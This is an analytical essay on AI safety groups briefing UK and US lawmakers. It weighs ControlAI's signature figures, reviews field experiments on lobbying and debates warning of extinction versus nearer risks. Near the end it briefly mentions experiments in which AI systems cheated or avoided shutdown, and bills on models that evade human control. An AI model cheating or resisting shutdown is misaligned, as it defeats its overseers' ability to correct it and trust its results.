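Staffers often asked Orpheus for a short version of his proposal written like a bill. He was proposing a licensing regime for advanced AI, but had only a paper of more than 20 pages describing it. Halfway through his trip he started carrying a one-page summary. If he did it again, he would bring draft legislation, a much shorter paper and some business cards.

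The Center for AI Policy had met with more than 50 congressional staffers and was drafting a model bill by December 2023, according to *Talking with people who speak to congressional staffers* (2023). The center published the bill in April 2024. It would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's deployment if the audit wasn't good enough. A year later, the center rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on officials.

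Once a group has a text, offices want to know who else supports it. One of the questions Green-Lowe heard most often was what some other group thought of his policy. An office doesn't want to spend effort on a bill that can't pass, and a bill's chances depend partly on who supports and opposes it. He could answer because his team kept in touch with industry, open-source developers, academics and rights holders in the music business, including those who disagreed with him. A legislative assistant needs this information before taking a proposal to the boss, and an AI expert may have none of it.

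British parliamentarians have less use for a draft bill, since ministers introduce most of the laws that pass. A parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises next steps earlier. A backbencher (an MP who is not a minister or an opposition spokesperson) can sign a statement, question ministers, host an event or ask for a debate.

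ControlAI usually starts by asking lawmakers to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which has three short paragraphs. One cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so signatories don't have to say personally that AI might kill everyone. Another has the signatory say directly that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The last calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI has also written a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

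Offices need different things from visitors than they did in 2023. Looking back on his meetings, Orpheus thought policymakers no longer needed to hear that AI mattered for national security, because most had accepted it. He now advises people to explain exactly how an AI system might come to act against its developers' intentions, and to bring something an official can use, such as legislative language or a memo requesting a specific action from a specific agency. He would write for a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert just assigned to AI, and spend less time rebutting critics. He also warns that American officials judge an international agreement by what it does for the United States, so appeals on behalf of humanity may not persuade them.

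### What the American meetings produced

Orpheus judged that about four of the staffers he met, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings, both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help move a bill. He found no region, party or other trait that would have identified them beforehand, though four people are too few to reveal a pattern. He thinks finding them and starting to get to know them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

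If he is right, the briefings were mainly a way to find existing allies. That would help fill a gap in Hall and Deardorff's theory, which takes the supply of allies as given. A group that can't identify allies from outside has to hold many meetings, including some that lead nowhere. Orpheus also believes he moved AI up some offices' priority lists. That is harder to check, and every other visitor is trying to do the same for their own issue.

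Green-Lowe says that congressional offices have three times accepted his group's edits to bills they were drafting. The edits strengthened a safety office's powers, for instance, or protected its officials' financial independence. He won't name the congressional offices because Washington convention forbids it, so outsiders can't confirm the edits or judge how much they mattered. None of the three bills passed. In 2025 several offices also invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. He was still trying to get them included when he wrote.

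One of Green-Lowe's examples is easier to check. A 2024 bill on nucleic acid screening would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers' identities, so that a terrorist couldn't order the ingredients of a weapon that AI had helped design. He says his organisation was the only one listed as endorsing the bill. He argues that when nobody endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts don't care about the risk. Endorsing a bill takes much less work than holding 406 meetings, and apparently any group that wanted to could have endorsed this one.

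### ControlAI's numbers

By May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of those she met had signed the statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staffers alone. Orpheus met almost only staffers. A briefing in Westminster is therefore usually with the person who can sign, while in Washington it is usually with someone who may or may not pass the message on.

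According to the latest totals in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and put its conversion rate at 48.5 per cent.

The 48.5 per cent rate covers only people who weren't supporters before they met ControlAI. It leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or who signed in person before the meeting started. Even if the rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatories, leaving 47 others. So well over a third of the signatories seem to have signed without a briefing changing their minds. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails, but these account for only an estimated five to ten of those signatories. The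 rest may have replied to ControlAI's own messages or followed a colleague's example.

The gap could be even larger, because some of the 160 meetings may have been follow-ups or meetings with staffers alone. Applying the same rate to the 126 parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed in person by February gives only 61 signatures.

The 48.5 per cent rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, which makes it more cautious because they were the easiest to win over. But it also excludes everyone who never agreed to meet, which has the opposite effect, because politicians who give up 45 minutes to hear about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore several emails. ControlAI wrote to every lawmaker in the UK, according to Andrea (2026), who also works there, and García Martínez's figures imply that she had briefed fewer than 60 of the 650 MPs by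 February. Only a controlled experiment could show how many of the others would sign after the same briefing, or how many of those who signed would have done so after reading an email.

The rise from one in three to almost one in two is also hard to interpret. If about 23 of the first 70 people signed, then roughly 55 of the next 90 must have, or about 60 per cent. García Martínez doesn't claim that her pitch improved that much. She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get because each was taking a risk alone. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were writing in, so many of the later meetings were with people who had already been partly persuaded by a colleague. Some of the people she briefed early may also have signed months later, which would raise the overall rate without any change in how later meetings went.

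ControlAI has since taken the method abroad, with very few people:

| Country | Staff | Reported briefings |
|---|---|---|
| US | About 1.2 full-time | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in about nine months |
| Canada and Germany together | 1 each | From about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months, by March 2026 |

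In March 2026 ControlAI counted 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries. These are counts of meetings, and there is no signature rate to compare with the British one. ControlAI also asks for more in the US, where it wants Congress to support a global ban on superintelligence and refuses to back substitutes such as a moratorium on data centres. The best sign of progress is in Canada, where Andrea credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Hearings take up committee time, so they require more of lawmakers than a signature does. Andrea testified at them, as did Max Tegmark and several other advocates of strict limits.

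### Is that fast for a British campaign?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others in the UK, concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient, and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, since lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. The group has worked with ControlAI on a tool that people have used to send lawmakers 140,000 messages. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft of the paper. The authors published the work so that others could criticise it.

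Their main claims come from dividing totals by the number of staff who worked on Parliament. The table gives the totals and the per-person figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Legislators | Time | Parliamentary staff | Per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
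| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI's total compares well only if all legislators count equally. MPs vote in the Commons, which decides whether a government bill survives, while members of the Welsh parliament have no vote at Westminster. About 46 of the 125 signatories are MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years also come to 35 a year, and it had fewer staff working on Parliament. ControlAI's number of MPs may be lower than 46. A reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay that cited the signatures as evidence of ControlAI's success, counted only 35 MPs when there were 112 signatories.

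The 16-month period is also open to question, because it starts in December 2024 and García Martínez says the briefings began that September. Over 20 months, the rate would fall from 94 a year to 75, below that of the People's Pledge.

The campaigns also differed in how much they asked of MPs. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment because signatories publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technically complex subject. They rate the Big Ask's as a small one because MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. But ControlAI's statement names no bill, whereas Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular one. ControlAI's statement also asks the government to do what Labour had promised in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign it without contradicting the party.

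ControlAI's best argument is that it started with so little. Labour insiders ran the People's Pledge, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days of its launch. The singer Thom Yorke helped launch the Big Ask, which had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI had no famous supporters and an issue that most parliamentarians had never thought about. Getting dozens of MPs and peers to sign anything under those conditions is impressive, but it doesn't show that briefings are the most efficient method, particularly as the authors chose the comparison campaigns themselves.

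The campaigns differ more in what followed. The Big Ask got its law, the Climate Change Act 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that took Britain out of the EU. ControlAI's signatures have helped bring about the March 2026 amendment, which 11 MPs co-sponsored, and two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium. When ControlAI passed 100 signatures, a government spokesperson told The Epoch Times that existing rules covered AI and that the government's position "has not changed" (*More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*).

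MPs risk little by signing the statement as long as no vote follows, so their signatures don't show how firm their support is. That would become clear only if the government opposed an amendment and told its MPs to vote it down, because Labour signatories would then have to choose between the statement and their party.

### Are these the right people to meet?

Companies in Britain go to ministers instead. Between October 2024 and December 2025, the AI industry had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count. Of these, 314 were at the technology department, about five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had roughly one meeting with a minister in the same period, and none at that department.

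The comparison is imperfect because ministers meet companies as part of their job, while ControlAI mostly sought out backbenchers and peers. The records also omit companies' private contacts with MPs. But ministers write the bills, so the companies were talking to the people who decide what goes into them, whereas ControlAI was talking to people who can put pressure on those ministers.

A reader who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018 made a similar objection about Congress, pointing out that Orpheus's account described dozens of meetings but never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that those in the bottom half are the easiest to meet. Their offices want to look influential, so their staffers see as many people as possible and make each of them feel heard. A newcomer could spend months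 in such meetings and come away encouraged without meeting anyone able to advance a bill.

Orpheus agreed that committees are extremely important, above all for a group with a particular bill. He thought the group could narrow down the committees likely to receive an AI bill to between one and three in each chamber. The group should then try to win over the chair and find at least one committee member willing to champion the bill.

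That advice is sound, but it concedes the main point. Orpheus didn't say how many of his meetings had been with offices on those committees. His defence is that he went to Washington to learn how offices thought about AI, raise awareness and test his ideas, not to pass a bill. Junior staff in an ordinary office are suitable for all three. García Martínez likewise tries out new arguments on staffers because they ask more questions and say plainly what they didn't understand.

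Green-Lowe accepts the objection for meetings with junior staff. He says that even the most unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a legislative correspondent, because humouring visitors is easier than turning them away. He argues that his own group got further, because legislative directors and committee lawyers met it repeatedly and contacted it for advice. He doesn't say how many of the 406 meetings were with such senior staff, and without that number the total is a poor measure of influence.

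The critic's argument is weaker over a longer period, because control of Congress changes. When ControlAI began its American briefings in mid-2025, Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could do little with what they heard. Committee chairs come from the majority party, so a change of majority can put such members in charge of the agenda. A group that had met only with powerful offices in 2025 would then have to introduce itself to many of the new chairs.

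## Does briefing legislators change what they do?

Almost half of the uncommitted lawmakers who met ControlAI signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed without a meeting. Political scientists measure the effect of a briefing by choosing at random which legislators receive one. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in what they do afterwards can be attributed to the briefing. These experiments have dealt with veterans' benefits, child welfare, college funding and tax letters rather than AI. Information changed what some officials did, but mostly when the policy was easy to support and they had reason to trust the source.

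### A caucus intern and sixteen bills

The experiment most like an ordinary briefing took place in the lower house of a southern state. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members. He wrote short research reports on 16 veterans' bills and arranged to meet with 76 legislators individually. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills and used the other twelve as a comparison. This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

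Legislators cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills he hadn't discussed with them and 13.5 per cent of those he had, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. After Zelizer adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the difference was 5.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. He describes the rise as more than 60 per cent, which is true relative to the low starting point, but it comes to about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings.

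One of the bills contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefing covered the flaw. Among legislators who did not hear about the flaw, 93 per cent supported the bill. Those who did were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill only afterwards, so the result is only suggestive. But if legislators had merely been responding to a friendly visit with goodwill, the briefing should have increased support for this bill too.

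The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of support, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. It had little effect on those who rarely supported the sponsor. Zelizer is less certain about this pattern because he couldn't randomise how like-minded legislators and sponsors were. Still, it is some evidence that a briefing can get sympathetic legislators to act, which the theory of lobbying as a subsidy left open, although cosponsoring a bill is a small action.

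In a separate experiment, a caucus of first-term members from both parties picked bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Members became more likely to cosponsor and vote for the bills they discussed, especially when the sponsor was from the other party. One-to-one briefings had made supporters more supportive without changing opponents' positions, whereas discussion in a bipartisan group seems to have narrowed the gap between the parties.

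The conditions were favourable for briefings to have an effect. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, but none represented veterans. The legislators were part-time and had few staff, so a short report could tell them something new. Zelizer doubts that one page from a caucus would change US senators' positions on a subject as prominent as Obamacare.

### The same information from a lobbyist

Zelizer was an insider in the legislature, which an AI safety group would not be. A year later, in the same legislature, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether that matters, with 81 members and another 16 veterans' bills (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The caucus staffer briefed some members, and an outside advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and already had strong relationships in the legislature.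 He met with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, after adjusting for the popular bills he happened to draw. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues think nonpartisan staff may be more credible than even well-liked advocates.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on one staffer and one advocate. The staffer had also produced the earlier result, so he may have been good at briefings. The advocate's 24 legislators, with four bills each, provide only 96 legislator-bill pairs, so an effect of 5 points would be hard to detect.

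The same paper includes three more experiments, all in a northern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. Lobbyists for colleges emailed a research brief or economic forecasts to randomly chosen legislators and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Each experiment included about 200 legislators, and none showed an effect. In the last one, nobody tweeted, whether or not a lobbyist had emailed them. An email is much easier to ignore than a visitor, so these results are weak evidence about face-to-face briefings. They suggest, however, that sending a good document to every office achieves very little by itself.

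Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by others. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a staffer could raise the legislator's public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, while calls from constituents may have had some effect.

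Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while someone is still drafting a bill or a committee chair is deciding whether to take it up. All four of Camp and colleagues' experiments began after the sponsors had largely settled the text, so they don't show whether edits to draft bills, such as Green-Lowe's, have any effect.

### Researchers matched with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Congress that randomly divided 96 offices into two groups. In one group, trained staff asked each office what it was working on in child and family policy, then introduced it to researchers who knew the subject. The researchers could write fact sheets, speak at briefings or comment on draft bills, but could not lobby. The other group received only research material that was already public.

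Over the next six months, 23.3 per cent more of the assisted offices than of the control offices introduced a bill that referred to research evidence. *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), a Social Science Space article by one of the programme's developers, describes this as 23 per cent more bills, but the figure in the paper is for offices. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the help changed how offices wrote their bills but not whether they took up the subject.

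A bill could qualify by calling for a new study, which is a fairly low bar, and Crowley and colleagues didn't test whether the bills were better or more likely to pass. They also surveyed staff. Those in assisted offices gave research a rating 7 per cent higher for helping them understand issues, but no higher for designing policies or for arguing about them. With three such measures and a p-value of 0.04 on the only one that differed, this could easily be chance. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the programme had no effect.)

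The programme started from what each office already wanted to do. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot. AI safety groups usually arrive with their own agenda, and the trial gives little reason to expect that they could get an office to take up a new subject. A group could use the same method with offices that already have an AI bill, by asking what they need before offering anything.

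### Mayors and tax letters

Cosponsorship and research language still fall well short of a change in policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, came closer to measuring one by working with Brazilian mayors, who can adopt many local policies themselves. At a convention in 2016, they invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor explained how to write such a letter and described several rigorous studies of its effects. In one, from Peru, a simple reminder had increased compliance by 10 per cent.

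Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended the talk. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the control group were using reminders, and attendance had raised that probability by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the effect of an invitation was closer to 4 points. That is still a large effect for a single talk given more than a year earlier.

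Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they were cheap, easy to introduce, not obviously controversial, and backed by good evidence. They acknowledge that mayors may have responded to learning that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked just as well.

In a second experiment, 764 municipal officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, then saw the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates about a third of the way toward the study's result, and further if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. Officials showed no sign of giving more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought. This is encouraging for anyone with a clear finding to report, but these officials were shown a numerical result and answered privately on a tablet, with no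 party or lobbyist watching.

### Donors and constituents

A briefing can't work if nobody senior attends. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. The people hoping to attend had all donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this only to some offices, chosen at random. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

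Kalla and Broockman note in a Scholars Strategy Network summary that these were ordinary donors. Offices may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group was unusually serious. Either way, a small research group that can't mention donors should expect to meet lower-ranking staff, as mostly happened to Orpheus in 2023.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law requires officials to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

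Groups that lack money may still be able to influence legislators by showing them what their constituents want. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, researchers polled 10,690 residents on the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* reports that those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. But Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from another field experiment that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion.

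Both can be true if legislators seldom look for polls but use one that covers their own district and arrives just before a vote. The national figures that AI safety groups usually bring to briefings don't cover a single district or arrive just before a vote. A district poll on a particular AI bill would be closer to what worked in New Mexico, though it would cost more and might show that constituents disagree with the group.

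### What carries over to AI safety

The face-to-face experiments with positive results had a good deal in common:

| Experiment | Policy | Who gave the information | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Veterans' benefits, with no lobbying on the subject | Caucus intern | Cosponsorship up 5 points |
| Camp and colleagues | Veterans' benefits | Caucus staffer | Cosponsorship up about 4 points |
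| Camp and colleagues | Veterans' benefits | Outside advocate | No detectable effect |
| Crowley and colleagues | Child and family policies the office had chosen | Researchers who could not lobby | More offices cited research, but no more introduced bills on the subject |
| Hjort and colleagues | Cheap, uncontroversial tax letters | Instructor at a convention run by the mayors' own association | Adoption up 10 points among those who attended |

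Few AI safety proposals are like this. A bill on outside audits imposes costs on companies that can send their own people to the same offices, and the effect of one briefing may disappear when the next visitor argues the opposite. Legislators who hesitated over a veterans' bill mostly needed to know what it would do and cost, which a page was enough to explain, but those who hesitate over a frontier AI bill may doubt that the danger exists, which experts still dispute. There are also no trials of AI audits like those of tax letters.

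Some AI safety proposals are better suited to briefings than others. The 2024 bill on nucleic acid screening was cheap and required little of anyone except DNA laboratories, so a short explanation might have won it several cosponsors. Incident reporting is a harder case, but legislators can now look at how it works in California. A ban on superintelligence is very different from a tax reminder, and we can't predict the effect of a briefing about a ban from a 5-point effect on veterans' bills.

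The finding about who speaks may carry over better, because distrust of advocates is likely to increase when a subject is contested. It is a reason to work through the House's bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A technical group could give the caucus accurate summaries of AI bills, including their flaws, and leave members' staff to explain them to colleagues. The group would get less credit and would have to accept that some of its summaries might reduce support for a bill it favours, as Zelizer's did.

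Legislators also learn from one another. In Zelizer's data, sharing an office with someone he had briefed had nearly 80 per cent as much effect as a direct briefing, though only for bills that reached the floor. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes another researcher's finding that when legislators join a new committee, their usual allies vote with them more often on that committee's subject. One well-informed member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee might therefore influence more votes than several members who aren't on a relevant committee.

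### Testing an AI briefing

A group that already plans to brief many offices could test whether its briefings work, with little extra work, by briefing the offices in random order. For example, a group that wants to brief 400 House offices about one AI bill could brief 200 of them in the first two months, compare cosponsorship in the two halves, and then brief the rest. Every office would still get a briefing. Congress publishes the names of cosponsors, so the group wouldn't have to rely on survey answers, which may just be polite. January 2027 would be a good time to start because no office will have cosponsored any bill in the new Congress yet.

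At the pace Orpheus kept in 2023, 200 meetings in two months would take three or four people. The harder problem is sample size. If 8 per cent of unbriefed offices cosponsor the bill, briefings would have to raise that figure to about 17 per cent for a test of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect the size of Zelizer's with the same reliability would take about 500 briefed offices and 500 unbriefed ones, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

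Zelizer avoided this by using many bills. A group could do the same by taking six AI bills to 200 offices and explaining a random three to each, which gives 600 office-bill pairs with a briefing and 600 without. That would be enough to detect an effect like his, but it would measure only the effect of explaining a particular bill. If the visitor also persuades an office that AI is dangerous, the office may cosponsor all six bills, and the comparison would miss that broader effect. The random order is the better test of a general warning about AI. A group could make that test more precise by repeating it in several state legislatures that have similar bills.

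The details affect whether anyone should believe the result:

- The group should ask for all the meetings before it draws lots, and include only offices that say yes. If it draws first and only four in ten accept, as with the mayors, even a good briefing will seem to do almost nothing. The result will then apply only to offices willing to meet.
- It should draw lots separately within each party. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that Democratic and Republican state legislators engaged differently with the same kinds of material.
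- It should brief the chair and members of the committee of jurisdiction straight away and leave them out of the comparison. Camp and colleagues did much the same with party leaders whom their lobbyist couldn't afford to skip.
- It should expect colleagues to talk. If briefed members persuade unbriefed ones, both halves will cosponsor more, and the measured effect will be too small.

Besides cosponsorship, an AI group could count legislators' floor speeches and press releases. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, used state legislators' public statements as an outcome in a randomised trial of another outreach programme. The group could also compare messengers by sending one of its researchers to some offices and a caucus member's aide to others. Asking an office to cosponsor a bill counts as lobbying, so a charity would have to keep the test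 within its legal limits. The group should also publish its plan before the first meeting, including which outcome matters most, because it will be under some pressure to find that its briefings work.

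## Should advocates talk about extinction or nearer risks?

None of the experiments on briefings was about AI, so advocates rely mostly on experience from their own meetings when they argue about whether a warning of human extinction works better than a warning about hacking. Some think a group should tell lawmakers plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with dangers that governments already deal with, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China. People on both sides often have the same fear, and they disagree more about what to say in a meeting than about AI.

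### The case for plain speech

The most committed supporters of directness are ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) says it informs lawmakers of the stakes "without mincing words". Nate Soares argues for directness at length in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

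Advocates who favor talking about extinction argue that lawmakers can't act on a danger nobody has told them about. ControlAI says that when it began, almost no one was talking to lawmakers directly about extinction risk, and many of the lawmakers it met had never heard of it. It also thinks a vague unease about AI won't be enough. Countries would have to spend money and diplomatic effort for years to prevent superintelligence, and they would keep doing so only if they understood what they were trying to prevent. Lawmakers who have heard only about risks like hacking would have no reason to support such drastic measures.

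The next premise is that expert warnings make the danger credible. If a listener is dismissive, Soares suggests asking what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. García Martínez also cites officials. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". These warnings show that serious people have this fear, but they can't show that it is correct, and a well-read staffer can name eminent experts who disagree.

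Soares adds that people pick up on embarrassment, so an advocate who seems ashamed of a belief teaches the listener to look down on it. He doesn't mean that advocates should be rude or overstate their certainty. They can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain their reasons, and work with him in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

The last premise is that advocates who fear extinction but talk only about terrorists may lose lawmakers' trust by sounding evasive. Soares expects a lawmaker to be exasperated if they come back a year later and say that everyone could die. García Martínez likewise tells advocates who believe in the extinction risk that concealing it helps nobody. This is plausible, though neither describes a lawmaker who stopped trusting a group after discovering a hidden concern.

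Soares's own evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official described much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares was also surprised by how many people endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't do so publicly. That reluctance matters more than the praise for a group seeking sponsors for a bill, because sponsors have to support it publicly.

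In the comments on the essay, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI says they used to think that people who joined over other complaints about AI would later become concerned about extinction. But when PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright did little better. This evidence may not apply to legislators, because PauseAI was recruiting volunteers, and a legislator can support a bill without joining anything.

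### The case for starting with nearer risks

Legislators write laws against particular harms. Ted Lieu told Politico in 2024 that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough for him to legislate. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). No committee is responsible for human extinction, whereas a bill about cyberattacks has an obvious committee, existing laws to amend and officials who could enforce it.

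Another premise is that staffers will end a meeting if a claim sounds strange to them. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy wrote in May 2025 that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When his team talked about mandatory security audits, staffers were respectfully interested and invited them back to meet more senior colleagues. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way for his group to bring that about.

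Supporters of this approach also argue that modest measures help prepare governments for stronger ones. Green-Lowe's model bill would have required large chip sellers to report their sales and helped the government hire people to analyse the data. He pointed out that a government with no list of data centres and too few analysts would need months to enforce a pause after deciding on one.

The blank stares Green-Lowe described were staffers' reactions to a request for a ban or a pause, though people often cite them as a reason not to mention extinction. His own center openly said it worked to prevent catastrophic risks. He was also defending its strategy to potential donors. We can learn little about the center's message from its closure, because *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure to hiring mistakes and to funders' preference for research over advocacy.

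ControlAI asks for a global ban in its congressional briefings, so some offices are evidently willing to hear about one. But the number of meetings doesn't show how many left staff confused or uninterested.

### Second thoughts about 2023

Orpheus took something close to the indirect approach in his meetings with congressional staffers. He mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI as part of a longer list of threats, but rarely made them his main point. He later told hath that he would probably emphasise them more if he did it again.

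He thought the culture among people working on AI policy discouraged what Orpheus and hath call "high-directness advocacy", in which speakers mainly try to convey what they believe rather than what will be well received. He accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, but was surprised by how strong the pressure against directness was. Since he never tried a blunter approach on a similar set of offices, he can't know whether it would have gone better.

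Soares advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to name the extinction threat and write rules strong enough to meet it, but nobody tried this. After Newsom vetoed the bill, a friend of his who had helped draft it concluded that it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He noted that Ted Cruz said regulation would set the US behind China and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the largest companies, both talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thinks the bill encouraged this, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly respond by asking for annual safety reports.

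Soares undersells SB 1047, which also had a duty of reasonable care and a shutdown rule. Buck, a reader who disagreed with him in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. He asked whom it would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would surely have opposed a stronger version too. Soares recalled thinking that an explicit bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he said this memory could be hindsight. They were partly disagreeing about the bill's purpose. Soares acknowledges that the veto fits both accounts.

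### The audience keeps changing

Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but by 2024 he wanted someone to name the harm. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte went through a similar change. In 2024 he said his colleagues had become more realistic and that AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". Two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers models that evade human control.

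Policymakers' attitudes haven't moved steadily in one direction. Orpheus found them open-minded in 2023, and Politico found growing scepticism in 2024, after a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. At the China committee's hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of one man fighting an army of identical agents, and said it showed misaligned AGI fighting humanity. Abby Babby (2025) concluded in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal and now needed to hear what America should do about it.

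Buck attributes the shift almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares gives more credit to people who had spent years explaining the danger bluntly, and to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown. He says staffers were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, which fits Orpheus's account. An advocate could not have predicted the scepticism of 2024 from either explanation.

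By late 2026 most members of Congress must have heard the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios notes that people in an AI lab may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Advocates who quote such a figure should explain where it comes from.

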